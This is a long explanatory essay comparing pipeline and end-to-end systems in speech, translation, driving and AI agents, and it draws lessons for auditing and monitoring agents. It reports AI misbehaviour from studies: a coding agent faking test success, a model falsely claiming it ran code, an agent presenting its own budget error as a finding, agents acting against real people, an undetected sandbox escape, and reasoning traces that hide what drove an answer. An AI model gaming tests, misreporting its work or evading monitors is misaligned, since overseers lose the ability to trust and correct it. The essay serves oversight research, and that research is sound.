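The choice of detector mattered a great deal. The removal step relied on a list of phrases that Whisper had produced for recordings without speech, such as "thanks for watching". Whisper's most common false phrase was "thank you", at about a quarter of the total, but Barański and colleagues left it off the list because people do say it. A filter that uses only the transcript can't distinguish a real "thank you" from a false one.

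*WhisperX* (2023) also found that cutting recordings with an external speech detector reduced both invented and repeated text. But an overly strict detector deletes quiet speech, as happened with the whispered messages in the dictation tests. Companies can also lose a check by accident. Zolkepli (2026) notes in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, does not offer Whisper's built-in thresholds.

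Developers can train the model itself to output nothing when there is no speech, but this has a similar drawback. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained partly on recordings without speech. It produced words for 7 of 42 silent clips, compared with 26 for OpenAI's large v3. But it recovered only 41% of the stock phrases that people actually said, compared with 70% for an unmodified model, and its error rate on English audiobooks was 10.6% instead of 3.5%. Training on Malay probably caused some of that loss.

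Zolkepli then ran a better-controlled test with 33 pairs of models. The two models in each pair differed only in whether their training included synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent, labelled with the correct words. Adding these recordings improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32 pairs and reduced invented words in 31. The best model wrote words for only 1 of the 42 silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. It still produced words for 48% of real recordings without a voice, so it would need a filter too.

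### Required terms in translation

A company may need its translation system to use approved terms. An engineer could enforce a term in a phrase table by editing the entry. With a neural system, developers can instead restrict the search to translations that contain the required term, or train the model to follow a glossary supplied with each sentence.

*Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) explains that restricting a translation model's search usually gets a required term into the output but can damage the rest of the sentence, while training the model to use required terms doesn't guarantee that they will appear. The translation company's system used required terms correctly over 10 percentage points more often than its baseline, on average, when translating from English into German, Spanish and Russian.

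Strictly enforcing a glossary can cause translation errors when a word has more than one meaning. If an electronics firm's glossary requires the German *Leiterplatte*, "circuit board", for "board", a system that always applies the rule will turn "the board approved the budget" into a sentence about a circuit board. Jaswal (2025), in *It Takes Two*, found that translations were consistently better when a language model decided from context how to use the glossary terms than when the terms were strictly enforced.

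A legal or medical translator might still prefer the strict version, since one wrong term could matter more than an awkward sentence. But a glossary check covers only the words on its list, so a translation can contain every required term and still leave out "not".

### The dispute between Waymo and Tesla

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says the company found that purely end-to-end designs were not safe enough for a service as large as its own. He adds that a car, unlike a chatbot user, can't refresh a bad answer. Waymo says it has tried such systems but has not published the failure rates behind its conclusion about their safety.

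Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that Tesla once used modules because they were much easier to debug, but found human values hard to write as code. In his example, a driver might reasonably cross into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, but only with a clear view and no approaching traffic. A hand-written planner needs one number for how bad the puddle is and another for how bad the oncoming lane is, and the right numbers change with the scene. He also argues that the interface between perception and planning loses information about uncertainty.

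Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz object that human driving is a poor guide to human values. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so a model that learns the most common behaviour will do the same. Developers then have to choose which recordings to use or which behaviour to reward, so they bring back the rules they removed from the car when they prepare the training data. This is a good objection to pure imitation, though choosing examples of good driving may still be easier than writing a formula for it.

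The two companies' arguments are partly compatible. A car could learn from data how early to brake for comfort and still have a fixed rule against driving through a red light. The arguments conflict when a fixed rule would forbid the best action. For example, a rule that never allowed the car into the oncoming lane would make it drive through the puddle or wait behind it.

Tesla has also restored some inspection points. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) reports that the driving network can produce a three-dimensional model of the scene or explain a decision in words. Engineers can use these outputs for training and debugging, and detach them when the car is driving. They also replay old failures in simulation to see whether a new network handles them better. The optional outputs can help explain a mistake afterwards, but they can't block a path unless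 another part of the system acts on them.

Waymo and Tesla both have a commercial interest in the answer. Waymo has spent more than 15 years on its approach, and Axios notes that the safety standards it wants others to adopt favour its head start. Tesla has millions of camera-equipped cars that can supply training data, and a design that needs no lidar makes those cars more valuable. Understanding AI suspects that the differences are smaller than either side admits, and that Tesla and the British developer Wayve may play down the modules in their systems to impress investors. Wayve's own diagram of its end-to-end model includes a "safety expert sub-system".

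No shared public test can settle the matter. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz compared Waymo, Tesla and Mobileye in a table and put a question mark for all three under average time between failures. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Yoshida that companies should be able to support their claims with test results. Philip Koopman added that if Waymo switched to an end-to-end design, its earlier safety record would not automatically apply to the new system.

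A useful test would run each company's software through the same closed-loop hazards, once with its checks on and once with them off, and count collisions and needless stops.

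## Agents: from written workflows to end-to-end training

Like speech recognisers and automated cars, AI agents began as chains of steps that engineers designed. In 2025 OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released research agents in which a single trained model chose the steps. Unlike a steering network, this kind of model produces a lot of readable text as it works, but the text doesn't always explain what the model does.

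### A research task in a written workflow

In a written workflow, developers' code and prompts fix which steps an agent takes and in what order. Suppose a user asks whether a city's lower speed limit reduced road injuries. A typical workflow might answer in four steps, using the same language model with different instructions:

1. Plan: the model lists what it needs to find, such as the date of the change and the number of injuries before and after it.
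2. Search: ordinary code sends each item to a search engine and downloads the top pages.
3. Summarise: the model condenses each page into a paragraph.
4. Check: the model drafts an answer from the summaries, and another prompt asks it whether they support each statement.

Every interface here carries text that a person can read, but information can still get lost. One page might report that injuries fell by 20% and that the police changed how they recorded injuries in the same year. If the summary omits the recording change, the draft will attribute the whole fall to the speed limit. The check will pass because it compares the draft with the summaries, not with the original pages. A person can find the missing fact in a minute or two by comparing the summary with the page.

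The workflow is also rigid. If the search shows that the city lowered the limit in two stages, the plan stays the same unless a developer has written a step for revising it.

### The same task after end-to-end training

OpenAI trained its deep research agent with end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, according to *Introducing deep research* (2025). The agent ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains that it could search the web, read images and PDFs, write and run Python code, and change course in response to what it found.

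In a simple version of this training, developers collect questions with answers that software can check. The model attempts each question several times and chooses every search, page and calculation itself. A program scores only the final answer. Write R_i for the score of attempt i and R̄ for the average score of all attempts at that question. The training software then gives every step in attempt i the weight

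R_i − R̄,

and makes steps with positive weights more probable and steps with negative weights less probable.

If two of eight attempts at the speed-limit question are right, the average score is 0.25. Every step in the two right attempts gets a weight of +0.75, and every step in the six wrong ones gets −0.25. Good and bad steps within an attempt get the same weight, so if the model misread a table but still reached the right answer, training reinforces the misreading too. Over many questions, the habits that lead to high scores become more common, including useful ones that no developer thought to write down.

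Moonshot trained its agent, Kimi-Researcher, in the same general way. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), the agent took an average of 23 reasoning steps per task and explored more than 200 web addresses. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely because of this training. 李 (2025) reported in *Kimi首个Agent开启小范围灰度测试 性能超OpenAI、Gemini* that the agent had no complicated prompts or preset process and learned for itself how to weigh conflicting information, when to switch tools and what to keep.

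The makers of deep research gave the same argument for merging the steps that NVIDIA's engineers had given about steering. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, they argued that optimising directly for the desired outcome gives much better results than combining models that nobody trained for the whole task.

One model thus came to do the planning, searching, summarising and checking. Its tool calls remained visible. A tool call is a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a piece of code, that outside software carries out. It is a true interface because the agent can affect the outside world only through it. The files an agent writes also remain visible, as does its reasoning trace, the text it writes before an answer or action.

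In the speed-limit example, a reviewer could see from the log of tool calls that the agent opened the page about police records. But the agent might never write a summary of that page, so the reviewer could not check whether it had accounted for the change in recording. The reviewer would also need more than three hours to spend just one minute on each of 200 pages.

### Practice in 2026

Research is now one of many tasks for general-purpose agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can research a topic online, analyse scientific data, fill in forms and test software. According to Moonshot AI's *Agentic search*, the company still trains its search product end to end, and the model chooses when to search and which tools to use.

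Developers have also put some structure back, as they did in driving. According to OpenAI, users of deep research have been able to limit it to trusted sites, follow its progress and interrupt it since February 2026. *ASearcher*, a search agent described in *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, scored 58.1 on GAIA, a test of practical questions that require tools. Its developers raised the score to 71.8 by adding the kind of steps a workflow designer would write. They used a separate model to summarise pages and combined the answers from 16 parallel attempts.

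Customers often see less of the reasoning than developers do. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the main providers in May 2026. OpenAI showed customers only summaries of reasoning traces. Anthropic offered full or summarised text, but some of its newest models omitted both by default. Google let developers view the model's thinking in one of its consoles.

### How workflow agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven systems in which agents with different roles work together on a task. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. Experts analysed 150 logs to define 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled more than 1,600 logs.

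About 44% of the failures came from system design, such as agents that repeated steps or had no clear stopping point. Another 32% came from poor coordination between agents, and 24% from poor checking. One system wrote a chess program, and its checker confirmed that the code compiled but did not test whether the program followed the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues also note that these systems often perform barely better than a single agent.

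Some hand-off failures are obvious. In the AgentVerse system, a model must first list a set number of agents in a set format. *MASLab* (2025) reports that, with a small Qwen model, 57% of AgentVerse's errors on a mathematics test were format errors that left it with no final answer. The paper chose this case because it was unusually bad.

Other hand-offs fail without any visible sign. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that estimated the probability of an event. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the chain produced a confident estimate anyway.

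### Finding the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* that it is hard for both people and models to find where a workflow went wrong, even with readable text at every interface. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts looked for the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Engineers use this substitution test on driving pipelines, but here the experts had to imagine the corrected run.

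The three experts spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements. Sometimes they had to revisit the websites an agent had used to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same job to GPT-4o, using three methods. These are the averages across two types of system, with and without the correct final answer to the task:

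| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halve the log repeatedly | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Of the three methods, reading the whole log was the most accurate at finding the responsible agent, but it was the least accurate at finding the decisive step and did worse than guessing. Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps in logs of 93 to 130 steps. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better.

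The methods were more useful when their results were combined across runs. In Magentic-One, a system of five agents, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failures. A developer could therefore learn which agent to improve first, even though the verdict on any single run was unreliable.

Newer methods do better. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a language model consider what would have happened if a step had gone differently. This method found the right step in 47% of failures by automatically designed teams and 29% of failures by Magentic-One. AgenTracer trains a small model on logs in which the faulty step is already known, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026). Its developers get these logs by deliberately introducing an error into a step of a run, or by replaying a failed run with a step corrected.

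Part of the difficulty is that there may be no single faulty step. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes can interact. The interfaces also carry free text. An engineer could check whether a phrase table had the right entry for a German word, but a plan or a summary has no single correct version to compare it with.

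### How end-to-end agents fail

An agent that learns from a score may learn to raise the score without doing the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI coding agent whose reward depended on passing tests. During training, the agent learned to end the test program early with the signal that normally means success, so it could earn the reward without writing working code. A written workflow could run the same flawed tests, but its steps would not change to exploit them unless somebody trained or rewrote it.

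Agents also report work they have not done. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, the research organisation Transluce (2025) found that the model claimed to have run code on a laptop, although it had no access to one. Transluce suggested that rewarding only final answers might encourage such claims, but it did not establish the cause, and language models made things up before they were trained this way.

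IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption* reported that OpenAI, when it launched deep research, warned that the agent could mistake rumours for authoritative information and often failed to convey its uncertainty. Readers of a long report with many citations may not notice either fault unless they open the sources.

More recently, the research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. This conclusion could easily convince a reader who had not checked the token budget.

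Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output higher than better work by people, which suggests that an agent's check of its own report is a weak safeguard.

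These results describe current agents well, but they are weak evidence about end-to-end training. Epoch did not run workflow agents on the same tasks, and a workflow built on the same model might have made the same mistakes.

Agents can also do much more harm than producing a bad report. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what the task called for. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the industry. Because the agents had internet access, their mistakes had immediate consequences, as a car's do.

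### Why a reasoning trace is only partly an interface

In a speech translation cascade, the translator receives only the transcript. A reasoning trace does not restrict the model in this way. Write x for the question and everything else the agent has read, z for the trace and y for the answer. The model produces its answer from

P(y | x, z),

so x can affect the answer directly as well as through the trace. The trace would be an interface in the full sense only if this always equalled P(y | z), meaning that x made no further difference once the trace was known.

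Suppose the user who asked about the speed limit also said they had campaigned for it. That remark might lead the model to answer that the limit worked, even though its trace discusses only the injury figures. A reviewer would check the figures and miss the actual reason for the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time.

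They also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of its traces.

The OpenAI coding agent, by contrast, often wrote in its traces that it meant to cheat the tests, and a monitor that read them caught far more cases than one that saw only the agent's actions. The difficulty of the task may explain why it wrote this down. A model can follow a hint without writing anything, but working out how to fool a test program takes several steps, and a model that can't do them all internally has to write some of them in its trace. A trace is therefore most informative when the model could not have solved the problem without it.

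Other studies find traces useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitors did far worse with only actions and outputs than with traces. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether monitors could catch agents doing hidden side tasks. Access to traces helped a great deal with GPT-5 but much less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of Sonnet's traces, and monitors often caught Sonnet without them, so the smaller benefit does not show that its traces were less faithful to its reasoning.

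### Hard problems without written steps

If traces are most reliable when a model needs them, they become less reliable as models learn to do more without them. AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. The best of the earlier models could solve problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra solved ones estimated to take about 40, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

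In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of tasks that models can complete without a written trace had doubled roughly every year. At that pace, an increase from 6 to 40 minutes would take about two years and nine months. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-6 Astra was well above the earlier trend.

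The AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

To look for the causes, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models reason without a trace and how well they can control what a trace contains. Reasoning without a trace improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text; a model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Developers try to lower perplexity in every new model, so this loss of visibility is a side effect of ordinary progress.

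Some architectural changes had the same effect. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, as draganover (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. A looped transformer passes its internal values through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes each token.

Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can increase a model's control over its trace. An earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce how well monitors could use traces. The two results are compatible, because a model may be able to control its trace without doing so in ordinary use. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that traces become less informative when the reward doesn't match what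 the developers want.

Training can also make traces more useful to monitors. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's output. This stage helped monitors with three models whose traces had deliberately been made less useful, and with some ordinary models. But a trace can predict an answer without giving the real reason for it. For example, a trace full of injury figures would predict the answer that the speed limit worked, even if the model gave that answer because of the user's campaigning.

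### What matches the earlier fields

Workflow agents lose information between steps much as translation cascades do, and a later step can make an early error more convincing. The parallel between end-to-end agents and end-to-end translation is looser. GPT-6 Astra's misreported experiment resembles a fluent translation with a missing word, but nobody appears to have counted such errors in workflow and end-to-end agents doing the same tasks, as translation researchers did for old and new systems working on the same text.

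Reasoning traces, like the readable outputs of jointly trained driving models such as TransFuser++, can be correct without determining what the system does.

As in driving, reinforcement learning should help agents recover from their own mistakes. It can also teach them to cheat the program that scores them. This fault was not prominent in speech recognition or translation because those systems learned mostly by imitating human transcripts and translations.

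Kimi-Researcher's scores on Humanity's Last Exam before and after end-to-end training come closest to a controlled test. But they measure only the share of right answers, and there is no score for a workflow built on the same model. The detailed studies of workflow failures mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, while Epoch and AISI tested models from 2026, so any difference between the two sets of errors could come from the models.

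## What the history implies for overseeing agents

Even without a controlled comparison of workflow and end-to-end agents, people who oversee agents can learn from speech recognition, translation and driving, where several of the hardest problems arose in both pipelines and end-to-end models. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. The older fields offer lessons for all three.

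### Counting severe errors separately

Average scores often hid the worst errors. For example, translation models trained on corrupted data scored about the same as one trained on clean data, although one of them inserted stock sentences where they did not belong. Averages can mislead with agents too. If two agents each finish 98 of 100 office tasks, both have a success rate of 98%, even if one leaves the remaining two tasks undone and the other deletes a customer's records while attempting them.

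A developer can avoid this by deciding in advance which errors count as severe, such as a payment to the wrong account, and measuring their rate separately. This takes a lot of checking because small audits usually miss rare errors, just as a short test of Waymo's cars around school buses could. If 1% of outputs contain an error, a random check of 50 outputs will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), even if the reviewer recognises every error.

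An audit that finds no errors still sets a limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p and the reviewer checks n outputs, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Fifty clean outputs rule out only error rates above about 6%, and 300 rule out rates above 1%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a reviewer would need 30,000 clean outputs, which would take 5,000 hours to review at ten minutes each.

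Reviewers can find severe errors with fewer checks if they start with the riskiest work. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 tasks, of which 2,000 involve payments or deletions. It makes 100 severe errors, 80 of them in those 2,000 tasks. A random sample of 300 from all the tasks has a 74% chance of containing no severe errors, while a random sample of 300 from the risky tasks would contain about 12 on average.

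This approach depends on somebody knowing where the danger is. Few people would have thought to check a transcript of someone retelling Cinderella for invented violence. Part of every audit should therefore still be random, even though that part will find fewer problems.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

The 3/n rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every error, but people often miss errors in fluent text. In one simulation, most physicians failed to correct mistakes in AI-drafted messages. The researchers could measure misses because they knew which drafts contained errors. Overseers can do the same by planting known errors among an agent's ordinary outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch.

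If reviewers catch a share s of the errors, the upper bound becomes 3/(s × n). Suppose they catch 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60%, and find no real errors in 300 outputs. The bound then rises from 1% to about 1.7%. With only 40 planted errors, the true share could plausibly be from 45% to 75%, and at 45% the bound would be 2.2%.

Researchers already test software monitors this way. In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), researchers give a model a hint, a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, or remembered facts about the user that could sway its advice. A monitor then reads the reasoning trace, without the final answer, and tries to identify the influence. In another test, the monitor predicts whether the model will claim to have finished a task despite lacking the necessary information.

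AISI tested a monitor that could read an agent's actions but not its reasoning. For the test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reported. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The figure also depends on both the model's skill at escaping and the monitor's misses, so it does not give the monitor's catch rate. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

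Planting errors takes reviewers' time, and somebody has to remove every planted error before the work reaches a customer. More seriously, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers may look harder when they know about the test. Overseers can make planted errors more realistic by copying them from past incidents, but the measured catch rate will probably still be higher than the catch rate for real errors.

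### Checking against outside evidence

As with automated cars, a check on an agent adds little if it shares the agent's faults. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another. If both models learned from similar data, the monitor may accept the false statement that misled the agent.

Overseers should therefore look for evidence the agent did not supply. If an agent reports that it has paid an invoice, a reviewer can check the bank's record, and if it summarises a web page, the reviewer can read the page. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) recommends treating an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted, and protecting the systems that record them as security-critical infrastructure. Rein notes that agents still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and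 that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and traces.

Gathering outside evidence can take nearly as much work as the task itself. Checking a literature review properly means reading many of the papers. For a forecast, there may be nothing to check it against for years.

Reading what the agent writes is also worthwhile, because traces often help monitors catch misbehaviour. Overseers can open an investigation because of a suspicious trace without closing one because of a clean trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for this: when a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a monitor may still catch some misbehaviour, but a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety.

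### Rerunning old failures

Updates can break things that used to work, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. After each update, developers should rerun the tasks that earlier versions failed, along with important tasks that those versions completed correctly. Rerunning an agent's tasks requires saving the files, web pages and account settings as they were during the original run, because live websites change.

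One successful rerun is weak evidence that an update fixed a failure, since an agent can act differently each time. Suppose the old version failed a task in one run out of five. If the update changed nothing, the new version would still pass a single rerun 80% of the time, but it would pass 14 in a row only about 4% of the time. A developer with 500 such failures would need 7,000 runs to test each one 14 times.

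These tests lose value if developers train on them. An agent can learn to pass the saved cases and still fail on a slightly different one, much as the driving planner PlanT 2.0 failed at roadworks when researchers removed the cones. Developers can hold some failures back from training and vary the details of others.

Korbak and colleagues describe a subtler risk. Developers may use a trace monitor to find loopholes that a model exploits in training, and then close them. Over several training runs, this could favour models whose traces reveal less.

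### What crash and incident reports contain

The number of incidents means little unless we also know the software version and the amount of use. Crash reporting for automated vehicles, running since 2021, is a useful precedent for AI incident reporting, but it also lacks this information.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a serious crash. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involve a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, even if the notice is a news report it has not verified.

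California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | US crash-reporting order | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Crash of a set severity with the system on | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
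| Usual deadline | 5 days, or monthly for less serious crashes of automated driving systems | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | None | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Software version | Required, but the company can request confidentiality | Not listed | Not listed |
| Amount of use | Not required | Not listed | Not listed |

The deadlines for SB 53 come from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, and those for New York come from the text published by the New York State Senate. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database, reports under SB 53 must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, lists the same four items for New York. A developer could mention the model's version in the description, but neither list includes it.

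The AI laws also leave more to judgement. A company can easily tell whether an airbag inflated, but it has to decide whether an incident is critical. New York's time limit starts once the developer knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that a critical incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait until it is certain.

In New York, one kind of critical incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that repeatedly deleted a customer's files by mistake would not fit that description.

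The rules differ partly because their purposes do. NHTSA looks for patterns that may indicate a defect, so it needs reports of many ordinary crashes. New York's legislature wanted authorities to learn promptly of emerging threats to public safety, according to the New York State Senate's text of the amended law. A rule designed for rare emergencies won't produce the data needed to calculate how often agents make common mistakes.

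The public also gets less information about AI incidents. NHTSA publishes most of each crash report, and companies can request confidentiality for only three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative. These fields are among the most useful for finding a cause. California's *SB 53* exempts AI incident reports from the state's public records law altogether.

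Better records need not take much work. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* estimates that all the companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on crash reporting, roughly a year's work for ten people. NHTSA also extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, partly because its own follow-up often came several days later. This suggests that a report's contents can matter more than its speed. But speed may matter more for agents if thousands of copies with the same fault are still running.

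Comparisons could mislead even when the amount of use is known. NHTSA warns on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a company whose cars record and transmit more data may report more crashes simply because it learns about more of them. For the same reason, an AI developer with good monitoring could look worse than a careless one.

Agents' work also has no natural unit like the mile, since a task can be a single web search or three days of programming. Counting particular actions, such as payments, deletions and messages sent, would give more comparable rates. Developers would also need to record each agent's instructions, tools and permissions, because the same model can be harmless with read-only access and dangerous with a company's passwords.

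### Structure, scale or readable reasoning

These practices can work with any design. There is more disagreement about how much structure developers should build into agents.

In a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that developers should supervise an AI system's process instead of its outcomes. They preferred systems that divide a task into steps people can understand and check separately. To find out whether iron supplements help, for example, such a system would look for studies, check each one's population, design and risk of bias, discard the weak ones, and summarise the rest. This approach can work for long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where developers have no outcomes to train on, and it leaves no final score for the system to exploit.

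The history of translation and speech recognition is awkward for this position. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end systems replaced structured ones in vision and language, and that end-to-end training can almost always improve any single measure. They hoped a process-based system could be preserved by rejecting changes that blurred the roles of its parts.

A commenter on the essay doubted this, because developers would face strong pressure to optimise for results. The commenter thought cost was a more likely reason for modular systems to survive, since developers can train a general component once and reuse it. The return of cascades in speech translation fits that prediction, as one team chose a cascade partly to be able to select each component separately. According to another comment, people's limited supervision time might be better spent on specifying the desired outcome.

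*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known case against built-in structure. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin because computation keeps getting cheaper. Building in human knowledge improves results sooner, but the advantage does not last. End-to-end speech recognition followed this pattern when it overtook hybrid pipelines.

Sutton's argument is about performance, however, so it does not show that the winning system's errors are easy to find. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) replied that learned systems still contain a lot of human design. For instance, engineers designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture.

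Sutton has since co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Such agents would be harder to oversee because a version number would no longer identify an agent's behaviour, and a test result might no longer apply a few days later.

Korbak and colleagues, a group of 41 researchers including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, want developers to keep models' reasoning readable. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, information passes from earlier layers to later ones and can return to the earlier layers only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the written trace, which current models usually produce in ordinary language. The researchers recommend that developers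 measure how well monitors can use these traces, publish the results, and consider those results before training or releasing a model. If further training makes the traces less useful, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

This goal can conflict with supervising the process. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks sound, it may learn to write plausible text that does not reflect how it reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues would still accept a small loss of readability for a dramatic improvement in how well the model follows human intentions. Winter (2026) is stricter, arguing in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability.

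A later paper, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), argues that a monitor can fail even if the model has to write its reasoning down. The trace may contain every step the model had to write and still omit the real reason for its answer. Korbak and colleagues had allowed for this possibility.

Bakker and Anwar distinguish between traces that omit the relevant information, traces that nobody can understand, and clear traces that the monitor misjudges. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. Overseers could find where monitoring broke down by looking for the first condition that failed, much as engineers look for the weak module in a pipeline.

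Readable traces are the easiest of these safeguards to adopt because current models already produce them. But AISI found that models can solve harder problems without writing any steps, so relying on traces alone is risky. The case for separately checked steps is stronger where people can't score the final result, even if those steps reduce average performance.

### Where the comparison breaks down

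Researchers could count a speech recogniser's errors by comparing its output with a correct transcript, but most agent tasks have no such reference. Two experts may disagree about whether a research report missed its most important finding, so a severe-error rate for agents will partly depend on who judges the outputs. The audit formulas can't correct for this, because they treat every output as clearly right or wrong.

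Agents can also take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. A car can do irreversible harm too, but it has to act within a fraction of a second, while an agent can often wait an hour for a person to approve a payment. Approval is therefore a more practical safeguard for agents than for cars. But people who approve hundreds of good requests may become complacent, as Uber's operator did.

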